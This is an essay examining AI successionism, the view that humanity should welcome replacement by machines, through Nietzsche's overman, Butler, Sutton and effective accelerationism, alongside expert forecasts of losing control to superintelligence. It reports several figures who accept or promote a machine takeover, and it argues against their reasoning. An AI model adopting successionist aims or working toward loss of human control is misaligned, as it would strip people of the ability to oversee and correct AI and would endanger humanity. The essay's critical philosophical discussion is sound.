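# Should humans welcome being surpassed by the machines they make?

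## What being surpassed means, and what it means to welcome it

Machines might surpass human beings by doing people's work better than people do it, taking over the decisions that people now make, or continuing to exist after the human species has died out. The idea that humanity is a stage on the way to something else is older than the computer. Its best-known form is Friedrich Nietzsche's overman, a figure beyond present humanity that he wanted people to aim for. Among technologists, the dispute over whether to welcome being surpassed by machines has grown over the past decade. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", a bias towards one's own species, because Musk did not share his view that people should let digital minds take over. The journalist Sigal Samuel recounts the quarrel in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).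 Some people now hold that a takeover by artificial beings would be good, or that someone should bring it about, a view called successionism.

Arguments about it often go astray at the start, because "surpassed" has at least three meanings and speakers slide from one to another.

### Three senses of "surpassed"

Outperformance means that things people make do better than people at tasks people value, while people continue to exist and stay in control. A pocket calculator outperforms every accountant at long division, but the accountant still chooses what to divide and can stop using the calculator.

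Loss of control means that machines, rather than people, make the decisions that shape the future. A small example is a bank where a scoring program decides every loan application and the clerk only reads out the result. People would lose control of the future if programs decided budgets, laws and the use of armies in the same way, and nobody could overrule them.

Replacement means that humans die out and artefacts exist in their place. The nearest everyday example is the farm horse, which farmers had little reason to go on breeding once tractors did its work. The example is only partial, because people still liked to keep horses and the species survived.

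People can be outperformed without losing control, as with the calculator, and can lose control without being replaced, as at the bank, where the clerk and the customers are alive and may even be content. The three are also not simply degrees of one thing, because people can lose control without being outperformed. A bank might hand its loans to a program that is cheaper than its old loan officers but has worse judgment. Replacement does end human control, but people might stay in charge until then. Suppose that each generation freely chose to bring up artificial companions and had fewer children than the generation before. The species would end even though nobody had taken anything from these people by force.

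Being outperformed, losing control and going extinct are logically distinct, but forecasters disagree about whether one would cause the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, two of which expect superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses the best human minds in every field. Experts in the "dominance" camp think that the operators of such a system could control it and use it to overpower their rivals. Those in the "extinction" camp think that the operators would lose control, either because the system would plan better than they could and evade every restraint, or because organisations afraid of falling behind would hand over one decision after another. Both camps expect AI to outperform humans, but they differ over whether engineers will find a way to keep control in time.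 Whether losing control would lead to extinction is a further forecast. The paper quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away.

Readers who move between this literature and the ethical one have to check how each uses its terms. Amadori and colleagues' "replacement doctrine" describes outperformance, in which machines take over many tasks while people carry on, at the least as owners and consumers. Their "extinction doctrine" also covers futures in which humanity survives in permanent subjection, because, they argue, such futures are about as grave and as irreversible as extinction. That grouping may suit a survey of dangers, but for the ethical question it fails to distinguish a world that has people in it from one that has none.

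### What machines already do better

Machines already outperform people at some tasks. Amadori and colleagues report that an OpenAI model came second in the world finals of AtCoder's heuristic programming contest in 2025. In 2026 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved number 1196 on the list of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, thought the solution fit for "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of perfect proofs.

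METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a broader measure. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, though METR warned that its current tasks cannot measure reliably above that length. A system still fails half of the tasks at its horizon, a rate few employers would accept from a person. Machines are further behind in physical work, and no general-purpose robot yet has the dexterity of human hands.

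People set the task and checked the answer in the contest and in these tests, so the results are evidence only of outperformance.

### Predicting, accepting, welcoming and promoting

Succession is the general word for artefacts taking over humanity's place, whether by loss of control, replacement or both. People also take different attitudes to succession, and four of these attitudes need separate names.

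People can predict succession, or think it probable, without welcoming it, and many who predict it are trying to stop it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Accepting succession means finding it tolerable. Samuel encountered this attitude in September 2025 at a New York symposium on the "worthy successor". Daniel Faggella uses this term for an artificial being so valuable that people should want it to determine the future. A researcher from a large AI company told her that human beings need not survive, and said "I'm okay with it". He reasoned that AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

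Someone who welcomes succession goes further and thinks the world would be better, or at least good, because of it. Promoting it means working to bring it about. Vox reports that the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement called effective accelerationism, urges people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense.

A person can hold one of these attitudes without the others, just as machines can surpass humans in one sense but not another. People accept their own deaths without welcoming them. A general who dreads losing control to machines might still hasten that loss by handing them decisions, because the enemy is about to do the same. Someone can also welcome an outcome and refuse to promote it, because a good world after humanity dies out doesn't justify every way of getting there. A world of flourishing machines might be excellent even if the only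 way to reach it were a massacre. The generations who freely choose not to have children would reach the same world while wronging far fewer people, if anyone.

Much of successionism's persuasive power comes from blurring these distinctions. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit expects ideologies to spread that present the replacement of humanity as "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". He thinks they will appeal to people because AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and such an ideology takes the pain away. Calling the replacement "inevitable" is a prediction, calling it "desirable" welcomes it, and calling it "heroic" promotes it. Accepting the prediction gives no reason to accept the other two, since many inevitable things are bad. Kulveit's explanation doesn't show that successionism is false, because a comforting belief may still be true, so the arguments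 for it need an answer on their merits.

Critics disagree about how much a person must believe to count as a successionist. The post *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the term to anyone who finds it acceptable for advanced AI to destroy human civilisation as "the next step in evolution". It also describes a weaker version, which accepts that AI will dominate people without killing them off, and gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of a "maternal" AI as an example. By the post's definition, the calm researcher in New York is a successionist. If the term requires believing that succession would be good, or that someone should bring it about, he may not qualify, because he may be merely resigned to it. This stricter definition is more useful because it picks out a claim that an argument can support or refute.

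### Who decides and who has experiences

Even on the strict definition, successionists may be recommending quite different things. The most useful distinction comes from Rudolf Laine, an opponent of successionism who has done AI safety research at MATS, a research training programme, and wrote the scenario *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025). In 2026, on his blog No Set Gauge, he divided successionism into two kinds.

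Laine uses "control successionism" for the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. He finds its mildest form entirely reasonable, because human institutions consist of people stacked into bureaucracies, and AI systems that nobody could corrupt might allow better ones. He is less sure about the highest level of decision-making, where he sees some reason to keep at least one human mind checking the grand strategy, though he concedes that human leaders have a mixed record. He rejects the idea that people are simply unfit to choose and to value, even in their own lives, and that AI systems should, of their own volition, do both for them.

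Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with no human or other organic life, in which only AI systems had experiences, would have moral worth and might be better than the present world or a more human future.

The two views are roughly moral endorsements of loss of control and of replacement, respectively, and a person can hold either without the other. Someone might want machines to govern because people would live better under them, a reason that would no longer apply if people were gone. Someone else might think a world of machine minds would be splendid but still insist that humans must decide whether it comes about.

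Unlike the bare idea of replacement, the experiential view also assumes that the machines would have phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. A thermostat registers heat but presumably experiences nothing. If the successors were like the thermostat in this respect, they might fill the galaxy with engineering and nobody would be there to enjoy it. Their success at tasks would not settle whether they have experiences, because a proof is equally valid whether or not its producer felt anything.

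Consciousness matters so much in this debate because of its link to moral status. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, while someone who smashes a parked car wrongs its owner. Many philosophers hold that only a being with experiences can have moral status, though others think that having aims of one's own might be enough. Either way, if machines had moral status, people would have a reason to treat them well, and Laine allows that civilisation may commit tragedies by mistreating AI systems that can feel. But the moral status of machines would not by itself support replacing humans.

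### Altered humans

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's ideologies, objects to the label "AI successionism" in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (6 October 2026). Torres argues that journalists who write only about "AI successionists" leave out a larger group of people who want posthumans (radically altered descendants of present humans) to take over from our species. They would get there by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Many of them reject AI successionism because they want the future to belong to transformed versions of themselves, not to separately built machines. Torres thinks the result is much the same for a human who is neither altered nor copied.

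Torres breaks the programme into two steps: create or become a posthuman species, then let that species replace humanity. People who support only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and people who support both hold the replacement view. Torres regards coexistence as wholly implausible, arguing that posthumans would run the economy, science and politics, while unaltered people would contribute nothing, use up scarce resources and soon die out as a result.

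The conclusion depends on a premise about posthumans' motives. People keep nature reserves and look after aged parents without expecting anything in return, and posthumans might care for unaltered humans in the same way. Torres can reply that nobody has shown that they would, and that the unaltered would be staking their existence on it. That is a serious worry about the coexistence view, but it does not show that those who hold the view want the outcome Torres predicts. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres also concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Calling such people pro-extinctionists mistakes a prediction about where their plans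 lead for a description of what they are promoting.

The objection is only partly fair to Samuel's article. Samuel did tell Vox readers that some guests at the New York symposium were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human beings and keep some version of humanity going. But Torres is right that the distinction between altered humans and separate machines settles less than it seems to. An uploaded mind that runs on a computer and remembers a human childhood is hard to classify as either. It is a survivor only if the person lived through the copying; otherwise it is a replacement.

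### Whose good counts

Torres's altered humans raise the question of who "we" are. The main ways of dealing with it appeal to either impartial value or partiality. Impartial value is value that does not depend on whose good it is or on who is judging. If pain is impartially bad, a stranger's pain is as bad as one's own, and so is a machine's, if machines feel any. Partiality is giving extra weight to one's own people, projects or kind. Few people blame a mother for being partial when she feeds her own child first.

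Most arguments for succession appeal to impartial value, and Laine has a parable meant to make them look absurd. A walker who loves a forest meets a "forest successionist", who asks what is so good about it. The walker mentions the smell, the insects and the rustling leaves. The successionist offers plastic plants and drones that would provide more of each, and calls the walker's attachment to real trees backward. Laine's point is that nobody can list everything they value, so a machine that maximized the listed properties and discarded the rest would lose something. Several readers were unconvinced. One replied that plastic makes the case too easy, and said he would gladly see many poorer forests replaced by one with taller trees, more species and no ticks. The parable works against anyone who claims to have a complete formula for value, but it does not show that nothing could be better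 than what exists.

One difficulty with partiality is deciding where to draw the boundary. Another reader told Laine that he felt no closer to human beings ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of machines, and expected neither to share his values. A third asked him whether he would then toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot. The first remark counts against the view that people care only about biological descent, while the question suggests that few people are as indifferent to descent as they may claim.

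Samuel tries to avoid the choice by arguing that value is always value to someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". Even if she is right, a conscious machine would be someone too, and its life could matter to it. Her principle therefore implies that a universe of unfeeling machines is not worth wanting, but it does not settle whose interests should prevail when those of people and conscious machines conflict. Favouring people in that case requires either a defence of partiality or an argument that the human future would also be better by an impartial standard.

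## Nietzsche's picture of the human being as a bridge

People who defend the human future, whether out of partiality to humans or on impartial grounds, usually assume that human beings are worth something as they are. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that humanity still had to earn its worth. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, his philosophical story from the 1880s, a wandering teacher tells a crowd that human beings are great because they lead to something else. The speech fills sections 3 to 5 of the Prologue. Admirers of superhuman technology have quoted it since at least 1990, but whether it supports them depends on its details.

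### The speech in the marketplace

Zarathustra comes down from a mountain after ten years alone and meets a hermit who spends his days praising God. He is surprised that the old man has not heard that God is dead. Nietzsche later explained that the phrase meant people could no longer believe in the Christian God. According to the philosopher Manuel Knoll in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, Christianity had given people a purpose, and Nietzsche wanted the overman to give them a new one that did not depend on another world.

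In section 3 Zarathustra reaches a town where people are waiting to see a tightrope walker. He announces that he teaches the overman and that the human being is something to overcome, and asks, "What have you done to overcome him?" He first argues, as if from natural history, that all creatures so far have created something beyond themselves and that it would be shameful for humans to be the ones who stop. People will be to the overman what the ape is to people, "a laughing stock or a painful embarrassment". He then turns to how his listeners live, begging them to stay faithful to the earth and to distrust anyone who offers hopes of a life elsewhere. He tells them that the greatest thing they could experience is an hour in which their own happiness, reason and virtue disgust them. The crowd takes the speech for an introduction to the tightrope walker and calls for the show to start.

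In section 4, Zarathustra uses the acrobat's rope as an image of humanity. "Mankind is a rope fastened between animal and overman", he tells the crowd, and the rope hangs over an abyss. Crossing is dangerous, but so is looking back or stopping halfway. People are great, he says, because they are "a bridge and not a purpose". People value a bridge for where it leads, not as a place to settle.

He adds that human beings are lovable because they are a crossing over and a going under. *Untergehen*, to go under, is the ordinary German word for the setting of the sun, and it can also mean to perish. The translator, Adrian Del Caro, notes that Nietzsche puns on this word and *übergehen*, to go over, so that going under is also a passage from the human to the overman. Zarathustra then lists the people he loves, and nearly all of them are giving something up. One seeks knowledge so that the overman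 may one day live. Another "works and invents in order to build a house for the overman".

The listeners only laugh. In section 5 Zarathustra appeals to their pride instead, and describes the most contemptible being he can think of, the last man. He has left the regions where life was hard. He still works, because work entertains him, but takes care not to strain himself. He takes a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. Nobody is rich or poor any more, and nobody wants to rule or obey, because both are too much trouble. "We invented happiness," the last men announce, and they blink. They can no longer despise themselves, so they have no reason to become anything else. Despite their name, they are not about to die out. Zarathustra calls them as hard to exterminate as the flea beetle, and the longest-lived of all. Knoll favours the explanation that the last man is called "last" because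 he thinks nobody could improve on him.

The speech fails to persuade the crowd, which shouts that it wants to be the last man and that Zarathustra can have the overman.

### Three readings of the overman

Nietzsche never describes the overman in detail, and readers have understood the figure as a later species, a cultural ideal, or anyone who overcomes himself.

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, defends the idea of a later species. He reads Nietzsche as holding that evolution moves in steps. Exceptional people, whom Nietzsche calls higher humans, cannot simply pass on their achievements to their children. But once there are many of them, and certain other conditions hold, several couples may give birth to members of a new species at about the same time. The Prologue's worms and apes fit this reading well, as does a notebook entry in which Nietzsche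 wants to achieve "a higher species than man".

Nietzsche's last books fit badly with the picture of the human being as a bridge. In section 3 of *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, he asks which type of human being people should breed and want. He states that his problem is "not what should replace humanity in the order of being", and adds that the human is an endpoint. In *Ecce Homo*, from the same period, he complains that "scholarly cattle" have suspected him of Darwinism because of the word "overman". Knoll gives these statements more weight than the Prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* because Nietzsche speaks for himself in them, whereas Zarathustra is a character trying to hold the attention of a crowd that came to see a tightrope walker.

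Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, answers that Nietzsche objected to Darwin's idea that living things strive mainly to survive, not to the claim that species evolve. Nietzsche thought that they strive for power. This explains the outburst in *Ecce Homo* well, but it is much less helpful for explaining *The Antichrist*, where Nietzsche raises the question of humanity's replacement but sets it aside. Knoll allows that Nietzsche may have toyed with the idea of replacement earlier. In an 1874 essay, Nietzsche wrote of a species that has reached its limits and is about to pass into a higher one. Even there, he was interested in what follows for society, and he concluded that society should produce great individuals.

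The cultural reading starts from those individuals. In section 4 of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche writes that a higher type has appeared repeatedly, in many places and cultures, and is a kind of overman in relation to humanity in general. He thinks this type has so far arisen by luck, and he wants people to produce it deliberately, chiefly, as Knoll reads him, through education, breeding and leisure. His examples include Goethe, whom he admired, but also Cesare Borgia, the ruthless Renaissance prince. He believed that high culture needed some form of slavery, and he called equal rights for everyone a "poisonous doctrine".

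On this reading the overman has already lived, which is hard to reconcile with *Zarathustra*. Zarathustra meets a group of higher humans in the fourth part and tells them they are not high or strong enough. Knoll answers that the distinction between higher humans and the overman belongs to the story and mattered little to Nietzsche afterwards. That may be right, but accepting it means setting aside the book in which the overman mainly appears.

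On the third reading, the overman is a person who has overcome himself. In the second part of *Zarathustra*, life tells Zarathustra that it is "that which must always overcome itself". Michael Hauskeller's *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman* (2010) describes the overman as someone strong enough to accept reality with all its pain, who would gladly live it all again exactly as it was. Nietzsche called the endless repetition of the same life the eternal recurrence, and the test is whether a person could want it. This reading fits the question put to the crowd, since each listener has to say what he himself has done. It fits the image of the bridge less well, because the people Zarathustra loves are working for someone who will come after them and do not expect to be that person.

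Probably no single reading of "overman" fits everything Nietzsche wrote, because he seems to have used the word in more than one sense. Brett Carollo (2022), in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, mentions that two of Nietzsche's translators, Paul Loeb and David Tinsley, distinguish its use for a superior species, for a superior individual and for something supernatural. The readings do agree that, whether the overman comes by birth, by education or by a person's own effort, he comes out of human beings who have worked on themselves. This holds even for Sorgner's new species, because its parents have to be higher humans, who become so partly by hard work.

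### Is transhumanism Nietzschean?

The quarrel over what the overman is grew out of a few sentences in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). Bostrom, a transhumanist himself, denied that Nietzsche was a major inspiration for the movement. He argued that Nietzsche had in mind the personal growth and cultural refinement of exceptional individuals, while transhumanists care about everyone's welfare and liberty. He thought they had at least as much in common with the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche, who despised Mill.

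Sorgner replied that Nietzsche and the transhumanists are deeply similar. Both regard human nature as unfinished, respect science, and want people to become more than they are. He finds the overman in the posthuman of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, a new species that could not interbreed with ours, but not in Bostrom's posthuman, which a living person might become while remaining human in a broad sense.

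Nietzsche clearly influenced transhumanism. Max More, who wrote some of the movement's founding texts, says in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman* (2010) that Nietzsche influenced him directly, and an essay of his from 1990 already put Zarathustra's question to religious believers. But More drew on Nietzsche selectively. He rejected the eternal recurrence as implausible and hostile to progress, although he knew that Nietzsche thought it inseparable from the overman. As Carollo points out, a philosopher can influence people whose views are incompatible with his own, so More's testimony doesn't settle whether Nietzsche's philosophy and transhumanism agree.

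Hauskeller thinks Nietzsche's views conflict with transhumanism. Transhumanists hope to make life happier, but Nietzsche denied that happiness is better than suffering and wrote that improving humanity was the last thing he would promise. Some transhumanists hope to copy their minds into computers, but Zarathustra teaches that a person is nothing but body. Transhumanists want to lengthen everyone's life, but Nietzsche called personal immortality a "big lie" and thought that most people die too late. The paper *Nietzsche's overhuman is an ideal. Whereas posthumans will be real* adds that the overman is a limit human progress can never reach, while posthumans are its next stages.

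Nietzsche relied on education as the means of surpassing the human, and he said little about technology. Sorgner tries to connect the two by arguing that educating a child and choosing its genes are the same kind of act, since in both cases parents decide for someone who cannot yet decide. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had objected that people can throw off their upbringing but not their genes. Sorgner answers that doctors can already reverse some genetic conditions, and that nobody unlearns a mother tongue. If the two acts are alike, Nietzsche's support for education gave him reason to support choosing genes as well.

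Sorgner may be right about reversibility and still miss a difference Nietzsche would have cared about. A pupil has to work for what she learns, while an embryo does nothing to get its genes. If education produces higher humans because it is a struggle, a method that removes the struggle is a poor substitute.

Knoll takes a middle position, which Nietzsche's texts support best. Nietzsche cared throughout his life about raising human beings above their present level, so transhumanists can loosely claim him as a forerunner. But he did not ultimately mean a new species, and he had a "blind spot" for what technology could do. Transhumanists are also talking about altered humans, so it is harder to claim Nietzsche's support for separately built machines.

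### Could a machine be the overman?

In *Last Man or Overman*, Michael Zimmerman (2011) asks whether it is possible to go that far. He reports that many believers in the "Singularity", the moment when machines become too intelligent for people to follow, claim the overman as a forerunner of their own goal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts that humans will hand evolution over to beings that are no longer organic. The argument from Nietzsche to such machines has five steps once its assumptions are filled in.

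1. Humanity's worth lies in what it can bring about beyond itself, as a bridge's worth lies in where it leads.
2. What lies beyond humanity is the overman, a being that far exceeds people in intelligence, creativity and power.
3. People can build machines that far exceed them in these respects.
4. So a machine that people build could be the overman.
5. So people should welcome being surpassed by such a machine, because it would fulfil the purpose that gives humanity its worth.

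The conclusion does not specify which kind of surpassing people should welcome. A machine could exceed people in intelligence while they stayed alive and in charge, and a bridge still stands after someone has crossed it. To support replacement, the argument has to rely on Zarathustra's talk of going under, in which he praises people who choose to sacrifice themselves.

Premise 1 needs a better defence than Nietzsche's name. Zimmerman says that in the end it doesn't matter whether Nietzsche would have approved of artificial successors, and that technologists who appeal to him gain a kind of "intellectual cover and panache". Nietzsche's own reason was that life without God needed a new meaning. That is a reason to look for some purpose, but people find purpose in their children, work and friends without supposing that any of it leads to the overman.

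Sorgner sides with the transhumanists, but he suspects that nobody can ultimately justify bringing about posthumans except to a person whose life gains meaning from the thought, "I wish to be the ancestor of a posthuman." If so, premise 1 gives a reason only to those who already have the wish. Premise 1 is also harsher than it looks, because if people matter only for what they lead to, those who lead to nothing do not matter. Nietzsche was willing to draw that kind of conclusion about most of mankind, but few people who quote his line about the bridge would agree with him.

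Premise 2 misdescribes the overman, who has a certain character and attitude to life. Nietzsche called Cesare Borgia a type of overman, but not for his skill at calculation. Nietzsche gives few glimpses of such a being. One is a shepherd in *Zarathustra* who is choking on a black snake. He bites off its head, jumps up and laughs as no human being has ever laughed. In *Superhuman Fantasies*, an essay for the magazine The Point, the philosopher of religion Nicholas Low (2026) takes the snake to be nihilism, the despair that comes from finding suffering meaningless. The shepherd still lives in a world with suffering in it, but the suffering no longer counts against life for him. A machine that cannot suffer has not achieved this change in attitude.

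Zimmerman imagines an engineer replying that we could find out which brain states go with courage, creativity and compassion and build them into a machine, along with artificial memories if it needs a past. Nothing in Nietzsche proves that this is impossible, but the reply makes premise 3 much harder to support. Outperforming people at mathematics or programming is no longer enough, because the engineer now has to build a being that can suffer and still affirm its life. Low sees no evidence that computers will ever have experiences of that kind.

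Even if someone does build one, the step from 4 to 5 still fails, because the meaning of "overcoming" changes between them. Zarathustra asks his listeners what they have done to overcome the human being, which in their case means themselves. Nobody can do that for someone else, just as nobody can get fit for someone else. A man who builds a forklift truck can move heavier loads, but he is no stronger than before. In the same way, people could build a machine that surpassed every one of them and remain as timid, vain or lazy as they were.

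### The last man's bargain

The crowd in the marketplace asks for the last man's comfort and offers Zarathustra the overman as a present. It assumes the overman can appear separately, without anybody changing how they live. People who leave discovery, government and risk to machines, and keep the entertainment and good health, would be accepting the same bargain. The last men find ruling a burden, so they would hardly notice losing control of the future. They also live longest of all, so humanity would survive in that future.

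The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believes that he is on the other side. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) he names Nietzsche's last man as an enemy, and under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen" he calls on people to turn themselves into the kind of people who can advance technology. Markets and invention drive each other upwards without end in his account, and intelligent machines extend what intelligent humans can do. Fortune (2023), covering the manifesto, summed up Nietzsche's superman, with a warning that it was simplifying massively, as the idea that technology would let humans determine their own fate. Nietzsche, with his blind spot for technology, held no such view. (Martin Heidegger did read him as the philosopher in whom the technological drive for power reaches its height, but that interpretation is controversial.)

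In The Point, Low argues that Andreessen's supermen would be "the 'last men' par excellence". In *The Birth of Tragedy*, Nietzsche attacked the faith that knowledge can heal every ill. He expected this faith to collapse and leave people in despair, because they would still suffer and would not have learned to live with it. Andreessen has that faith in a pure form, since he holds that more technology can solve any material problem. Low writes that the overman overcomes the fear and hatred of suffering, whereas Andreessen wants to leave suffering itself behind. Earlier, Low (2024) traced the mistake to confusing the superhuman with mastery and control, and asked who Andreessen means by "us" when he promises that the machines will serve us.

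Low's charge applies more to the world Andreessen wants than to the people who would build it. The last man avoids strain, but Andreessen praises competition and admires Elon Musk for running his companies like a dictator. Andreessen also defends markets by arguing that they divert people who would otherwise raise armies into "peacefully productive pursuits", and Low finds these views hard to reconcile. The manifesto seems to call for a few people to strive very hard so that nobody has to afterwards.

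A reader can also accept everything Low says about Nietzsche and still agree with Andreessen about suffering. Wanting a world without childhood leukaemia is neither contemptible nor a sign of hating life. Low shows that Andreessen can't claim Nietzsche's support, but that doesn't settle whether Nietzsche was right about suffering, and many people will prefer Mill's view.

### Making something greater than oneself

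A defender of the machine overman can give a better reply than Andreessen's by arguing that making something greater than oneself is a way of overcoming oneself. The forklift was an unfair example because building one requires so little of anybody. A better example is a chess teacher who trains a pupil until the pupil beats her every time. She has had to master her wish to be the best player in the room, so she has changed as well as the pupil.

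The Prologue supports this reply. Zarathustra complains to the crowd that all other creatures have created something beyond themselves, and one of the people he loves is an inventor. More observes that Nietzsche never ruled out technology as a means of self-overcoming. Zimmerman adds that Nietzsche admired both great works of art and the artists' sacrifice of ordinary happiness to make them. Zimmerman can imagine the plan to build superior beings winning Nietzsche over, because it would be humanity's greatest work of art and a dangerous one. The superior beings might not be friendly, and people who knowingly take that risk are not last men.

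The reply works only for some people, some of the time. Self-overcoming applies only to the people who build the machines. Most of humanity would have no part in the work and would one day find itself surpassed. Zimmerman himself says that so large a gamble calls for a wide public conversation, and asks how far its enthusiasts may go before others have a say.

The makers' own role might also be short. Bostrom's history quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Its inventors might have overcome themselves, but machines would invent better than their grandchildren could, so the grandchildren would need some other way to avoid becoming last men.

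The inventor whom Zarathustra loves is also building a house for the overman, and he does it because he wants his own going under. Zarathustra never praises anyone for arranging the going under of other people. In the Prologue, a tightrope walker is surpassed against his will. When he is halfway across, a man dressed like a jester runs out behind him, shouts that the walker is blocking the way for someone better, and jumps over him. The walker sees his rival win, panics and falls. The jester is faster, but Zarathustra does not call him the overman. He kneels beside the dying man, tells him that there is nothing contemptible in having made danger his vocation, and promises to bury him. That night, sitting by the body, he reflects that human existence is still without meaning, and that "a jester can spell its doom".

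## The argument that machines are the next stage of evolution

Nietzsche's Zarathustra tells the crowd that every creature so far has created something beyond itself. Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, had applied the same idea to machines twenty years before Nietzsche wrote that speech. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he predicted that machines would succeed humanity as rulers of the earth, and he told his readers to destroy them. Several later writers have made the same prediction but welcomed it.

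### Butler's prediction

Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life that descends from the lever, much as animals descend from simpler creatures. He says the watch developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive them to extinction. People keep the designs that serve them and abandon the rest, and he argues that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He concludes that people are making their own successors, because each improvement gives machines more power and ability to regulate themselves.

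Butler predicts that people will lose control of machines and become to them what horses and dogs are to people. The machines will treat people kindly, since they need people to build, fuel and repair them, and people will probably be better off tame than wild. The machines will even be morally superior, with no jealousy or greed. Although he makes this future sound rather attractive, Butler calls for "war to the death" against machines of every sort. If anyone objects that people can no longer live without machines, he answers that this proves people are already slaves.

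Butler's call to war relies on partiality to human beings, which he appeals to near the end of the letter when he addresses "the well-wisher of his species". Nothing in the letter's natural history supports the call, so a reader without that partiality could accept the whole prediction and take the machines' side. The letter is partly a joke, but it shows that the prediction does little to settle whether humans should welcome being surpassed.

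Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country that has abolished advanced machinery. A civil war there between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" had killed half the population. The treatise that started the war opens by arguing that later machines may be conscious even though present ones have little or no consciousness. The writer reasons that anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have denied that conscious beings could come from it, and would have been wrong. He fears no existing machine, but he is alarmed by how fast machines improve and wants to stop their development while people still can.

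He also argues that machines may not always be servants. People who don't use the best machines fall behind those who do, so competition forces everyone to keep improving them. This happens even if the machines have no ambitions of their own. An opponent in the novel replies that machines are extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has a longer forearm. If so, people who build better machines are altering themselves. Butler took this view seriously, and his preface to *Erewhon* traces it to a second newspaper article.

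### Writers who welcome the prediction

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, thought that evolution had a destination. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death in 1955, he argued that matter tends to form increasingly complex arrangements and that consciousness rises with complexity. He expected human minds to converge at the "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. He did not expect machines to displace people. He was confident that the end would be good because he believed God was drawing evolution towards it. Writers who keep the upward direction but leave out God need another reason for that confidence.

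Richard Sutton's argument does without a destination. Sutton is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
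2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans enhanced by AI. His argument therefore doesn't favour separate machines over altered humans, and it implies that ordinary people will lose control, not that they will die out.

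Sutton then asks listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he counts four great stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People could understand a designed mind and change it on purpose, and it could design others in turn. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this stage and can choose to regard the machines as their offspring, a comparison that Hans Moravec and Robin Hanson have developed into a separate argument. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced".

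In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author who goes by bayeslord base effective accelerationism on physics. They begin with "dissipative adaptation", an idea associated with the physicist Jeremy England. Matter continually driven by an outside energy source, such as sunlight, can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. Living things are such arrangements, and they spread by copying themselves. Jezos and bayeslord claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). They see evolution, intelligence and capitalism as instances of this process. Their movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up, and it has "no particular allegiance"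 to biological life.

They credit the British philosopher Nick Land with an earlier version of the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In an essay for Aeon, *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê writes that Land set out to attack human narcissism, people's belief that reality revolves around them even though they and everything they value will die. In about 1988 Land thought that a revolt against capitalism would best cure people of this illusion. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because its endless innovation was likely to produce a superintelligence that would expose the limits of the human mind.

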